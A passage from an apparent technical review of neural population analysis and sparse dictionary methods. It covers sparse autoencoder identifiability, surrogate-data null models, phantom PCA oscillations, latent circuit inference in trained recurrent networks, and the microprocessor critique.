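The second way applies when the variables determine the class, as when someone labels a photograph. The class can depend on a compressed version of the variables, so the network may have fewer units than there are variables. If at most k variables are active at once and the compression meets the spark condition, the trained network's encoding meets it too. Sparse coding can then recover all the variables, provided the encoding is known.

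Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 variables and 8 units. When the encoding was known, sparse regression recovered the variables almost perfectly for one, two or three active variables, while ordinary least squares explained only about half of their variance. When an algorithm learned the dictionary from the activity alone, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 for one active variable and lower for more. With only one active variable, the data lie along 16 separate rays, which determine the dictionary, so the imperfect correlation comes from the fitting procedure. Zhou and Klindt state in the abstract that dictionary learning gives perfect recovery, but their theorem covers only a known encoding.

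#### Trained models and macaque cortex

The true variables are unknown in real systems, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have each isolated the same variables, the most interpretable units in each should closely match units in the other. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically and computed its highest correlation with any unit in the other system.

The two measures were positively related for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks, and more weakly for three language models. The comparison in inferotemporal cortex, which supports object recognition, used the responses of 58 neurons from one macaque and 110 from another to 3,200 images. The correlations in the two directions were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). Even a clear correlation would be weak support for the theory in cortex, because neurons with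 less noisy responses should both look more interpretable and match other neurons better.

### What does a sparse autoencoder recover?

Sparse autoencoders rarely meet the conditions of the classical theorems, and researchers have recently looked for conditions closer to practice. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove uniqueness without assuming that the number of features is known, although their result still allows a factorization to split a feature into several similar directions. Their conditions include few active features per input, nearly perpendicular feature directions and little co-occurrence between features. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

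With 256 features, that limit is about 6%. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit. Many real concepts have co-occurrence far above it. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs.

#### Right directions, wrong code

An autoencoder can find the correct directions and still return the wrong code, because its encoder usually calculates each latent with a single weighted sum and a threshold. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features whose directions are 120° apart in a plane. If the features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an autoencoder with exactly the right directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

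Part of this error is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. These values are the only nonnegative code with at most two active features, but the encoder does not recover this code either, because each feature lowers the others' sums. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when two features almost never occur together.

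In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee a stable code. They also give conditions under which two training runs must nearly agree on both. The reconstruction error has to be low, the features have to occur in varied combinations, and the dictionary has to roughly preserve lengths for any combination of the directions active in two inputs. The last condition is easier to check than the classical version, which covers every possible combination.

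In simulations with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, two standard autoencoders shared 11% of their active latents after matching. Allowing negative values, penalizing overlap between directions and calculating the code in five steps raised this to 99.7%. The standard version was at a disadvantage because the simulated codes included negative values, which it can't represent with a single latent.

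The five-step encoder brought no such gain in stability on activations from real language and vision models. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimization, because the same encoder had the lowest reconstruction error. But that error was 0.148 on the language model, compared with 0.001 in the simulation, and their bounds vanish only as the error approaches zero. Another possibility is that the activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions.

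#### Local minima

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can stall before it reaches a solution that the theory covers. For example, an autoencoder might have two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and be trained on two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first latent responds to both features and writes (0.5, 0.5), while the second never responds, the total squared error is 1, although separate latents would reduce it to zero. As long as the same latents respond to the same features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the error. Changing both at once might, so this point isn't necessarily a local minimum, but it can hold up gradient descent.

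The training method therefore matters even when the data follow the model. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,000 sparse features in 768 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent exceeded 0.95. An autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents recovered 85% of the features, while one with a standard L1 penalty recovered none. When some latents were fixed to known feature directions, the first autoencoder recovered 88% of the remaining features, but fixing latents this way on real activations requires labels.

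### When the theorem holds and the answer is still wrong

Noise can make a unique decomposition useless in practice. In the two-trial TCA example, the matrix M that turned the first trial into the second scaled the two loading directions by factors of 3 and 0.5. If M is written with those directions as axes and noise adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries, the estimated loadings turn by about 2°. If the scaling factors had been 1.1 and 1, the same noise would turn them by about 32°. Kruskal's condition holds in both cases because it requires only that the trial factors not be exactly proportional, even if they are nearly so.

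More data can reduce the effect of noise, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong. For example, when two pulses overlap too much, sparse component analysis selects a shared signal and a difference signal over the true sources. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that sparse dictionaries have a similar bias, even with perfect optimization. Suppose two perpendicular features are active with strengths 3 and 4. Encoding them separately gives an L1 penalty of 7, but a single latent that points along their sum gives a penalty of only 5. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to give every combination its own. As the dictionary gets wider, more combinations get their own latents, until every ray of data has one and the dictionary no longer describes the parts that make up the data.

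The same reduction in the penalty explains why these dictionaries break up hierarchies. If one latent stood for dogs and another for labradors, every labrador would activate both. The penalty is lower with one latent for labradors, which includes the dog direction, and another for all other dogs. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Among 3,700 latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, no pair broke the optimality condition on the kind of text used for training. The absence of hierarchies in such a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network lacks them.

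## How can real population structure be told from a by-product of simpler statistics?

A decomposition can be unique and still reflect only simple properties of the data. Firing rates change smoothly over time, neurons' responses are correlated, and similar conditions evoke similar activity. These properties can make population activity look low-dimensional, well demixed or rhythmic without any further coordination between neurons.

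For example, suppose a monkey reaches in eight directions and, at a given moment, every neuron's rate is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the reach direction. The eight population responses then lie in a plane, however many neurons there are, and the responses to 80 directions would too. Finding a two-dimensional population code therefore adds nothing to what the tuning of single neurons already implies.

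To test whether population structure is more than a by-product of simpler statistics, researchers compare the recordings with surrogate data from a null model, which keeps some simple properties of the data and randomizes the rest. The result of the test depends on which properties the null model keeps.

### Why a shuffle can be too weak

Suppose two unrelated neurons drift slowly, and both have rates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six successive time bins. Their correlation is 1, so the first principal component captures all the variance. To test for coordination, an analyst shuffles the time bins of neuron 2. The first component now captures (1 + |r|)/2 of the variance, where r is the new correlation. Only 2 of the 720 possible orders, the fully rising and the fully falling one, give 100%, so the analyst gets p ≈ 0.003 and wrongly concludes that the neurons are coordinated.

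However, two neurons that each drift steadily in this way always have a correlation of 1 or −1. A null model that kept the drift would therefore give a share of 100% every time, making p = 1. The small p-value shows only that the rates are smooth, which was already known. Finer time bins make this misleading p-value even smaller, since with ten bins only 2 of about 3.6 million orders match the data.

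Other shuffles keep more of the data's properties. The random time shifts in the seqNMF test preserve each neuron's smoothness but break its timing relative to the other neurons. Shuffling condition labels across trials, as in the decoding test for demixed PCA (dPCA), shows whether a component carries information about the condition. Neither procedure keeps the correlations between neurons' average responses, so neither can show that a pattern reflects more than those correlations.

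### Surrogates that match three covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed a stricter null model, tensor maximum entropy, in *Structure in neural population recordings*. According to Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (2018), this model preserves three simple features: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of signals across neurons.

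Write the trial-averaged activity as x(n, t, c), for neuron n, time t and condition c. The method first subtracts a mean chosen so that what remains, y, averages to zero at each time, for each neuron and in each condition. It then calculates a covariance for each index. For times i and j, this is

C(i, j) = Σₙ Σ_c y(n, i, c) · y(n, j, c)

and the covariances across neurons and across conditions have the same form. Among all the probability distributions that match the mean and these three covariances, the method takes the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most random one. To draw a surrogate data set from it:

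1. Find the principal patterns of each covariance. This gives one set of time courses, one set of neuron patterns and one set of condition patterns.
2. Multiply one pattern of each type together to form a building block, and do this for every combination. Give each block a variance of 1/(αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ), with one constant for each of its three patterns. Adjust the constants numerically until the blocks' variances add up to the three covariances.
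3. Draw an independent Gaussian strength for each block, add up the blocks and restore the mean.

The surrogates match the covariances on average, but not in every draw. They don't preserve the interactions, meaning which neuron pattern follows which time course in which condition.

The analyst runs the same analysis on the recordings and on many surrogates, often 1,000. The p-value is the share of surrogates that score at least as high as the recordings on a chosen test statistic. Surrogates that match fewer properties of the recordings can show which property explains a result. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three kinds. The first matches only the covariance over time, the second also matches the covariance across neural dimensions, and the third also matches the covariance across stimuli. If the recordings score significantly higher than the first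 two kinds but not the third, similarity between the responses to different stimuli may be enough to explain the result.

### The test statistic has to fit the claim

Some claims can't pass this test. The share of variance captured by the first few principal components depends only on the covariance across neurons. The surrogates have the same covariance, so they are about as low-dimensional as the recordings by construction. Low dimensionality could still be a real and useful finding, but testing it requires a null model that doesn't preserve low dimensionality.

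Demixing is a less extreme case. In the surrogates, the stimulus and decision signals are each a random combination of the available neuron patterns. With 15 equally strong patterns, two random combinations typically lie about 75° apart, which is enough for a weighted sum to separate them when noise is low. dPCA should therefore find fairly clean stimulus and decision components in many surrogates too, so a high demixing score is poor evidence that the brain has arranged the two signals specially. A better statistic would measure something that a random arrangement rarely produces, such as a decision signal unusually concentrated along one axis.

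Rotations do involve the interactions that the surrogates destroy. In monkey motor cortex during reaching, the population state seems to rotate in the same direction for every reach, from a different starting point. jPCA, a variant of PCA, looks for planes with such rotations. In one of these planes, the activity in a condition is

x₁ = a cos t − b sin t

x₂ = b cos t + a sin t

where a and b set the starting point. The amount of cosine in x₁ has to equal the amount of sine in x₂, and the other two amounts have to be equal and opposite. A surrogate contains cosines and sines of the same average strength but draws all four amounts independently. On average, half of its variance then rotates one way and half the other way.

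Elsayed and Cunningham found that rotations in motor cortex were stronger than in surrogates that matched all three covariances, which is a much harder test to pass than a comparison with shuffled data. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used the same control for recordings from people with paralysis, because a rotation can appear by chance in any data set with enough dimensions.

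The outcome also depends on how much data there is. In the example above, suppose at least 90% of the variance in the plane rotates in one direction. If the conditions vary in only two independent and equally strong ways, 5.6% of surrogates will do as well, compared with 0.5% if they vary in four such ways. The same rotation would therefore be significant only in the second case.

*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found that neural rotations were significant against 1,000 surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals. A nonsignificant result for a handful of muscles would therefore have been weak evidence against rotations in muscle activity, so the researchers compared the muscles directly with equally small random samples of neurons.

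### Oscillations that come from PCA

PCA can produce oscillating components from data that don't oscillate. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn traced this to two common properties of the data, smoothness and shifts in time or space. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

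Smoothness causes oscillations because neighbouring time points have similar values, so the component that captures the most variance changes slowly. The next component has to be uncorrelated with the first, and it captures the most remaining variance by changing sign one more time. Each further component adds another change of sign, so together they look like a series of increasingly fast waves.

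An extreme case is a large population in which every neuron's rate follows its own random walk, so that each step is independent of all earlier steps and of the other neurons. After we subtract each neuron's average, the k-th component's time course approaches

cos(πkt/T)

where T is the length of the recording. The component captures a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plotting the second component against the first gives a clean parabola. An analyst might describe this as a low-dimensional trajectory with a turning point halfway through the trial, although nothing happened at that time.

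Time shifts have a similar effect, as in the derivative-like decision components that Kobak and colleagues considered likely artefacts. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated neurons with identical bell-shaped responses at random delays. The principal components again looked like derivatives of one another, and the first two traced a horseshoe.

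Shinn showed that cross-validation doesn't reveal these oscillations to be artifacts. Held-out neurons are just as smooth as the others, so they give the same waves. Changing the length of the analysis window is more informative. In the random-walk example, the first component always completes half a cycle per window, so doubling the window halves the component's frequency, while a true 3 Hz rhythm would stay at 3 Hz.

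The reaching paper tested whether delays could also explain the rotations in motor cortex. It simulated neurons that were tuned to the movement but responded at different delays, which did produce rotations. It then reassigned responses between conditions separately for each neuron, while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. The simulated rotations didn't depend on the original match between neurons and conditions, but the rotations in motor cortex did. Delays alone therefore don't explain the recorded rotations well, although the paper also warns against relying on small numbers of neurons or conditions.

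### Are loadings random or grouped?

Another kind of structure is grouping in the loadings. Each neuron might mix the task variables in its own way, or neurons might fall into groups with similar mixtures. Kobak and colleagues found a single cluster of dPCA loadings in each of their data sets, but other studies have found more than one group.

One test is the projection angle index of response similarity (PAIRS). It represents each neuron as a direction in a space of task responses and measures the angles between neurons with similar directions. If these angles are smaller than they would be for random directions, the neurons form groups. The original version draws the random directions uniformly, while the elliptical version, ePAIRS, draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as the data.

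PAIRS and ePAIRS can disagree even when the neurons form no groups. Suppose the neurons' stimulus and decision loadings are independent and Gaussian, but the stimulus loadings have three times the standard deviation. About 80% of neurons then lie closer to the stimulus axis than to the decision axis, compared with 50% if all directions were equally likely. PAIRS could count this as nonrandom, but ePAIRS would not, because the random neurons it uses for comparison also tend to lie closer to the stimulus axis. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, therefore call ePAIRS the more conservative test for detecting nonrandom mixing, and PAIRS the more conservative test for concluding that mixing is random. However, ePAIRS can miss a group whose effect on the covariance is enough to explain the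 small angles.

The two tests have mostly given opposite results in different brain areas. Raposo and colleagues used PAIRS on rat parietal cortex in 2014 and found no groups. Hirokawa and colleagues used ePAIRS on rat orbitofrontal cortex in 2019 and found clear groups, each related to a few variables such as confidence or reward size. The choice of test can't explain this disagreement, because PAIRS is more likely than ePAIRS to find groups.

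Finding groups also doesn't mean that each group represents one variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe another study of rat orbitofrontal cortex that found clear clusters, but every task variable could be decoded from every cluster. Researchers can also sort neurons into types when there are no groups. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* reports that the distribution of neurons' scores on the relevant principal components had a single peak, with no obvious clusters. It then defines response categories by other rules, including cutoffs on how much of a neuron's response the components explained. Such categories can help describe the data, but they aren't evidence of separate populations.

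#### A comparison across 43 regions

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed the disagreement in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by applying one analysis to many areas in the same task. They used public recordings of more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of mouse cortex, made while mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. Within individual regions, groups were rare and limited to primary sensory areas, but groups did appear when the researchers compared neurons across the whole cortex. The paper was published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*.

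This dependence on scale is one possible explanation for the conflicting results. If an experimenter pools neurons from two areas with different response patterns, a test can find two groups even though each area is a continuum. The areas don't have to be very different. Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that researchers could tell which region a neuron came from with surprising accuracy, although most neurons within a region behaved as generalists.

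Recording methods may also contribute. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, co-author Liam Paninski argues that studies with single electrodes tend to overlook quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require using both recording methods in the same area and task.

The comparison doesn't show that groups are rare in every task. Mice turning a wheel face fewer demands than rats weighing confidence against reward, and neurons that differ only in their response to an untested variable would look alike. Kaufman and colleagues also warn that these tests quickly lose statistical power as the number of response dimensions grows. They recommend simulating data with groups of a known size to check whether the test would have found them. Without such a check, failing to reject randomness doesn't show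 that the loadings are random.

### Can a by-product still matter?

A pattern that simple statistics explain may still be useful to the brain. If a downstream neuron can decode the decision from a weighted sum of firing rates, it can do so even when those statistics predict how the signals are arranged. The null model tests whether the pattern goes beyond what the covariances predict, not whether the brain uses it.

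Covariances are also not obviously simpler than population structure. Connections between neurons can make activity smooth and correlated, and in that case a null model that preserves these properties already includes an effect of the circuit. Elsayed and Cunningham's approach is still reasonable for testing claims of structure beyond known correlations. It is less suitable for deciding whether the correlations gave rise to the population pattern or the reverse.

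Random mixing is the clearest case where a lack of structure might be useful. Posani and colleagues argue that diverse responses let a linear readout separate the task conditions in many ways, so the same population can support many tasks. But random loadings alone aren't enough, because the mixing must also be nonlinear, and the nonlinear parts must differ across neurons.

The maximum entropy surrogates are Gaussian, so they can include negative firing rates, which real neurons can't have. A statistic sensitive to this difference could lead analysts to reject the null model even when the neurons have no coordinated dynamics. Analysts can check for this by simulating nonnegative neurons with similar covariances and no such dynamics.

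Even a convincing rejection of the simpler explanation doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the structure. Rotations in motor cortex, for example, can be real and still originate partly outside it, although many researchers had assumed that they arise from connections within it. The feedback-controller paper trained artificial networks to control a model arm and found rotations in their activity even without recurrent connections, because the sensory feedback from the arm also rotated. Recordings from monkeys showed rotations in somatosensory cortex too.

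Humphries distinguishes the weak principle that dimension reduction is a convenient tool from the strong principle that it reveals how circuits actually compute, and shows that seemingly harmless analysis choices can make either appear true. Surrogates don't remove this problem if the analyst tries several preprocessing steps or test statistics and reports only the one that gives a small p-value. The analyst has to fix these choices in advance or repeat the whole selection on every surrogate.

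## Do the methods recover the mechanism of a trained recurrent network?

Surrogate data can show that a pattern goes beyond simpler statistics, but not what produces it. To find out whether a method recovers a mechanism, researchers need a system they can open up, and many of them use a trained recurrent network. In such a network, each unit's activity depends on the inputs and on the other units' earlier activity:

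dy/dt = −y + f(Wy + Bu)

Here y is the activity of all units, u is the input, W and B are the recurrent and input weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output solves a task.

The trained units often have mixed selectivity, much like prefrontal neurons. In the network, unlike in a brain, researchers can record every unit, read every weight and push the activity in any direction. This access doesn't by itself reveal the mechanism, because even a network of 50 units has 2,500 recurrent weights, and a list of them explains very little. But researchers can use it to test a proposed explanation, by changing the connection or signal thought to matter and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

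### Axes and dynamics in the 2013 network

Mante and colleagues trained a network on the task their monkeys performed, giving it noisy motion and colour evidence and a context signal. They found axes by regression, as they had for the monkeys' recordings, and the network's activity looked similar to the monkeys'. Irrelevant evidence moved the activity along its own axis but had little effect on the choice.

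The axes showed that both kinds of evidence were present in both contexts, but not why only one affected the choice. To explain this, the researchers used the network's equations to look for states in which the activity barely changes once the stimulus is off, and found that these states form a line in each context. This line attractor stores the accumulated evidence, because the activity stays wherever the last input left it. Close to the line, the dynamics are nearly linear. According to *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a brief input i there moves the activity along the choice axis by s · i, where s is the selection vector.

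A two-dimensional example shows where s comes from. Let c be the position along the choice axis and m the activity along the motion axis:

dc/dt = km

dm/dt = −m

A pulse of motion evidence sets m to 1. As m decays, it pushes c to k. The sum c + km stays constant, so the selection vector is (1, k), and its dot product with the input (0, 1) is k. If k is 1 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context, the pulse shifts the choice by 1 in the first and has no lasting effect in the second. Activity along the motion axis decays identically in both contexts, so that axis alone could not reveal the difference.

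The trained network worked in a similar way. The inputs and the choice axis kept nearly the same directions across contexts, while the selection vector turned to align with the relevant input and lie almost perpendicular to the irrelevant one. Regression on task variables doesn't give the selection vector, which describes how the network responds when its activity is perturbed. Mante and colleagues could calculate it because they had the network's weights, but nobody has the weights for prefrontal cortex. Their network therefore shows that this mechanism can produce activity like the monkeys', but not that the monkeys use it.

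### Different mechanisms behind similar activity

A change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the selection vector. If k stays at 1 in both contexts, but the motion pulse arrives as (−1, 1) instead of (0, 1) in the colour context, the pulse first moves c to −1, and the dynamics then bring c back to 0. The pulse again has no lasting effect on the choice, and the activity along the motion axis is the same as before. Only a brief dip in c distinguishes this mechanism from the first, and other choice-related activity could hide the dip in a recording.

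In general, the difference between an input's effects in contexts 1 and 2 is

s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · (i₁ − i₂) + ī · (s₁ − s₂)

where a bar means the average over the two contexts. The first term on the right comes from changes in the input and the second from changes in the selection vector. Any mixture of the two with the right total produces the same choices. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* arrives at three components, because a changed input can act on the choice axis directly or through the dynamics.

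*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports that this framework showed existing recordings could not distinguish between the two explanations. Experiments with rats also suggested that individuals may use different mechanisms. The paper uses low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights are made up of a few simple patterns. The equally good models that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted to the monkey recordings are an example of the same ambiguity.

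### Fitting a small circuit to the activity

Regression axes don't include any influence of one task signal on another. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) build these influences into the decomposition:

y ≈ Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + bu)

Here x holds the activity of a few nodes, and each column of Q contains one node's loadings on the units. The columns are perpendicular and have length one. The nodes influence one another through the connections w and receive the task inputs through b. The small circuit must both fit the activity and produce the correct choices.

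Langdon and Engel trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on the context task and fitted a circuit with eight nodes, two each for the contexts, directions of motion, colours and choices. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in test data, and its main connections were easy to interpret. Each sensory node excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes that were irrelevant in that context.

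They did not rely on the fit alone. If the circuit is right, the network's own weights should contain it:

QᵀWQ ≈ w

The two sides of the relation had a correlation of 0.89, although the fit used only the activity, not the weights. This agreement is informative because the relation is exact only if the fit is perfect and the activity varies along enough directions, which is unlikely in a task with so few inputs.

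The loadings also translate a change in the small circuit into a change in the full network. To alter the connection from node j to node i by δ, the researchers alter the weight from unit q to unit p by

δ · Q(p, i) · Q(q, j)

For example, if unit p has a loading of 0.5 on a colour node and unit q has a loading of 0.4 on the motion-context node, the weight between them changes by 0.2δ. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes in this way, colour began to affect the network's choices on motion trials, as the circuit predicted. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made right choices less frequent on colour trials. These perturbations are the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because a circuit that only fitted the activity would not be expected to predict their effects correctly.

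#### Two hundred networks

Training the same kind of network again can produce different weights, so Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks to similar performance. They fitted 100 circuits to each one and kept the ten best. The ten best circuits for a single network had almost identical connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. The variance of the connections was about four times as large across networks as within one.

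The circuits formed three clusters. In the largest, the connections for the two contexts and the two choices had similar strengths. In the other two, these strengths were uneven, with stronger inhibition of some sensory nodes and stronger self-excitation to compensate. Circuits from one cluster fitted networks from another significantly worse, even when the researchers re-optimized the loadings. The networks' activity therefore contained information about the mechanism that performance alone did not.

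A shuffling test supports this conclusion. The researchers reassigned the activity to different trial conditions but kept the correct inputs and outputs, so circuits fitted to the shuffled activity could still perform the task. Their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real activity. The task requirements alone therefore cannot explain the original result.

#### How the account differs from that of 2013

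In the 2013 account, irrelevant evidence remains in the population at nearly full strength and has little effect because the selection vector is almost perpendicular to it. Langdon and Engel instead find that context signals inhibit the irrelevant evidence, so it is weak along the axes that drive the choice. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Langdon and Engel's networks also had selection vectors that changed with context. They regard these vectors as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The inhibition appeared in all 200 networks and in versions with other nonlinear functions or fewer constraints on the inputs.

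The main disagreement is about prefrontal cortex. Langdon and Engel refitted the 2013 recordings and found that irrelevant evidence was significantly suppressed along the new axes in both monkeys. When they set the connections between the nodes to zero, the method found axes with much less suppression, as regression had. Both kinds of axes therefore exist in the same data. The axes found with connections explained 11% of the total variance in monkey A and 7% in monkey F, while those found without connections explained only about 1%.

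The researchers returned to a trained network to find out which axes matter for behaviour. A linear decoder found a strong motion signal on colour trials, but pushing the activity along the decoder's weights hardly changed the network's choices. Pushing it equally hard along the circuit's motion axis did change them. The researchers conclude that demixing may be the wrong goal for finding signals that drive behaviour.

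This is weaker evidence against the 2013 axes than it seems. The 2013 regression coefficients estimate a signal's loadings, which can differ greatly from the weights that read the signal out, just as the encoder and decoder axes of demixed PCA can differ. Stimulating the network along a decoder axis may therefore fail even if the corresponding regression axis would work. Stimulating the same network along its regression axes would be a fairer comparison.

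Langdon and Engel also found that, when motion and colour favoured opposite choices, irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on trials where the monkey made an error, as expected if inhibition had failed. However, an error on such a trial is also a choice in the direction of the irrelevant evidence, so any choice signal along the sensory axes could make that evidence look stronger. They checked that correlation with choice did not explain the suppression itself, but the comparison with error trials is more sensitive to this problem.

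### Networks that learn or perform many tasks

Williams and colleagues used a trained network to test whether tensor component analysis can follow learning. The network learned to report whether a noisy input was positive or negative overall, and they decomposed its activity across training trials. One component captured the main change. Its strength grew as the network improved, and its loadings separated units that preferred positive inputs from those that preferred negative ones. Sorting the recurrent weights by these loadings revealed an orderly pattern of connections. The loadings therefore gave some information about the wiring, but the network had to report only one quantity, so there was little to demix.

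Networks trained on many tasks are harder to decompose. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one network on 20 tasks and calculated each unit's task variance, which is how much its activity differs between the conditions of a task. Units formed clusters that took part in different sets of tasks. Task variance shows which tasks a unit is involved in but not what it computes, and it misses any signal that is the same in every condition.

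Driscoll and colleagues (2024) extended this work by analyzing the dynamics. As Zimnik and colleagues describe it, networks trained on 15 tasks learned a small number of component computations (the shared dynamical motifs), reused them across tasks, and could therefore learn new tasks quickly. Confirming the reuse required linearizing the dynamics, as in the 2013 network. When the units' activity could not be negative, the motifs were sometimes visible in single units. With tanh units, whose activity can be positive or negative, most units took part in many computations.

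Zimnik and colleagues therefore applied sparse component analysis (SCA) to a tanh network. One component followed the relevant stimulus whichever of two input channels carried it, while others were specific to one channel. Another reflected the decision, and it reversed between a task that required responding towards a remembered stimulus and one that required responding in the opposite direction. A further component changed abruptly at the cue to respond, in a similar way across conditions and tasks. Neither single units nor PCA showed these roles as clearly.

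The components suggest that the network combines the inputs, forms a decision and holds it until the trigger arrives, a strategy that Zimnik and colleagues call putative. They don't show which dynamics implement it. In some of the tasks, the stimulus stays on during the delay, so a steady component could simply follow the input. In others, the stimulus disappears, so a steady component would need a memory mechanism. Motifs describe that difference directly, whereas SCA describes only the signals. A stronger test of the strategy would be to push the activity along the trigger component before the cue and see whether the network responds early.

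### Could the methods explain a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a system that people designed and fully understand. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and other early computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. A good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, and which circuits perform each step.

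"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running three video games, and the methods did not explain how the processor works. Removing a single transistor had no effect for 1,565 of the transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. The other 385 were each necessary for some games but not all. A researcher could wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game, but the transistors implement simple functions that are not specific to any game. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they did not directly control it. The average activity in different regions of the processor was also rhythmic, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

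Nonnegative matrix factorization did better at finding real signals. Jonas and Kording used it to extract six components from the chip's activity during *Space Invaders*, then compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two components matched opposite phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The demixing partly succeeded, but these signals mainly coordinate the chip's operations, so finding them reveals little about what the chip calculates. Correctly matching a component to a known signal is therefore not enough to identify a mechanism.

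The researchers acknowledge that they simulated only the start of each game, so many of the chip's operations never appeared in the data, and that their linear factorization could not represent a hierarchy. They accept that brains and processors differ in many ways, but argue that there is no obvious reason the methods would work better on a brain.

#### Replies

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that ten seconds of activity with no player is not behaviour. They agree that the analyses failed, but they think this was because there was no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer would first study how the score and the objects on the screen respond to the joystick, then ask how the chip produces those responses. They think recording a complete game would not have helped without this first step.

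Latent circuit inference partly follows this advice, because the analyst specifies the task's inputs and outputs before looking for the connections between them. The drawback is that the analyst also decides in advance what the nodes represent. If a network uses an intermediate signal that corresponds to no input or output, an eight-node circuit with these labels might spread that signal over several nodes.

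In NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster argues that Jonas and Kording, who removed transistors, would have learned more by stimulating them. A researcher could control one transistor and measure its output, then do the same with small groups and larger circuits, to work out the logic gates, the adders and eventually the hierarchy. This would probably work for a chip, where small circuits have well-defined inputs and outputs. Benster acknowledges that it is unclear what the equivalent modules of a brain are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

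The replies differ partly over what should count as an explanation. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. The six components of the microprocessor are economical, but they leave out most of the computation. The latent circuit comes closer to meeting both requirements, since its 64 recurrent connections, together with the loadings, predict the effects of changes to the network's 2,500 weights. However, the trained network was an unusually easy case. Eight principal components captured 97.9% of the variance in its activity, whereas the latent circuit's axes captured at most 11% in prefrontal cortex.

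## How do task subspaces differ from overcomplete sparse dictionaries?

Regression, demixed PCA (dPCA) and the latent circuit all describe a population with fewer components than it has neurons, usually with a small subspace for each labelled task variable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more components than the network has units and is trained without labels. The two approaches suit different data, and an example with three features in two dimensions shows why.

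### From a code for images to a code for neurons

SAEs descend from a model of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote an image I as a weighted sum of small patterns φᵢ and looked for the patterns and weights aᵢ that minimize

‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

Here S is a penalty, such as |a|, that is lower when a few weights carry most of the activity. The patterns don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than input dimensions. On artificial images built from known sparse patterns, the method recovered those patterns even when they weren't perpendicular. On patches of natural scenes, it learned mostly small, oriented patterns like those that simple cells in primary visual cortex respond to. PCA gave patterns that spread over the whole patch, few of which resembled anything known from cortex.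 Olshausen and Field (1997) then studied the overcomplete case in more detail in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

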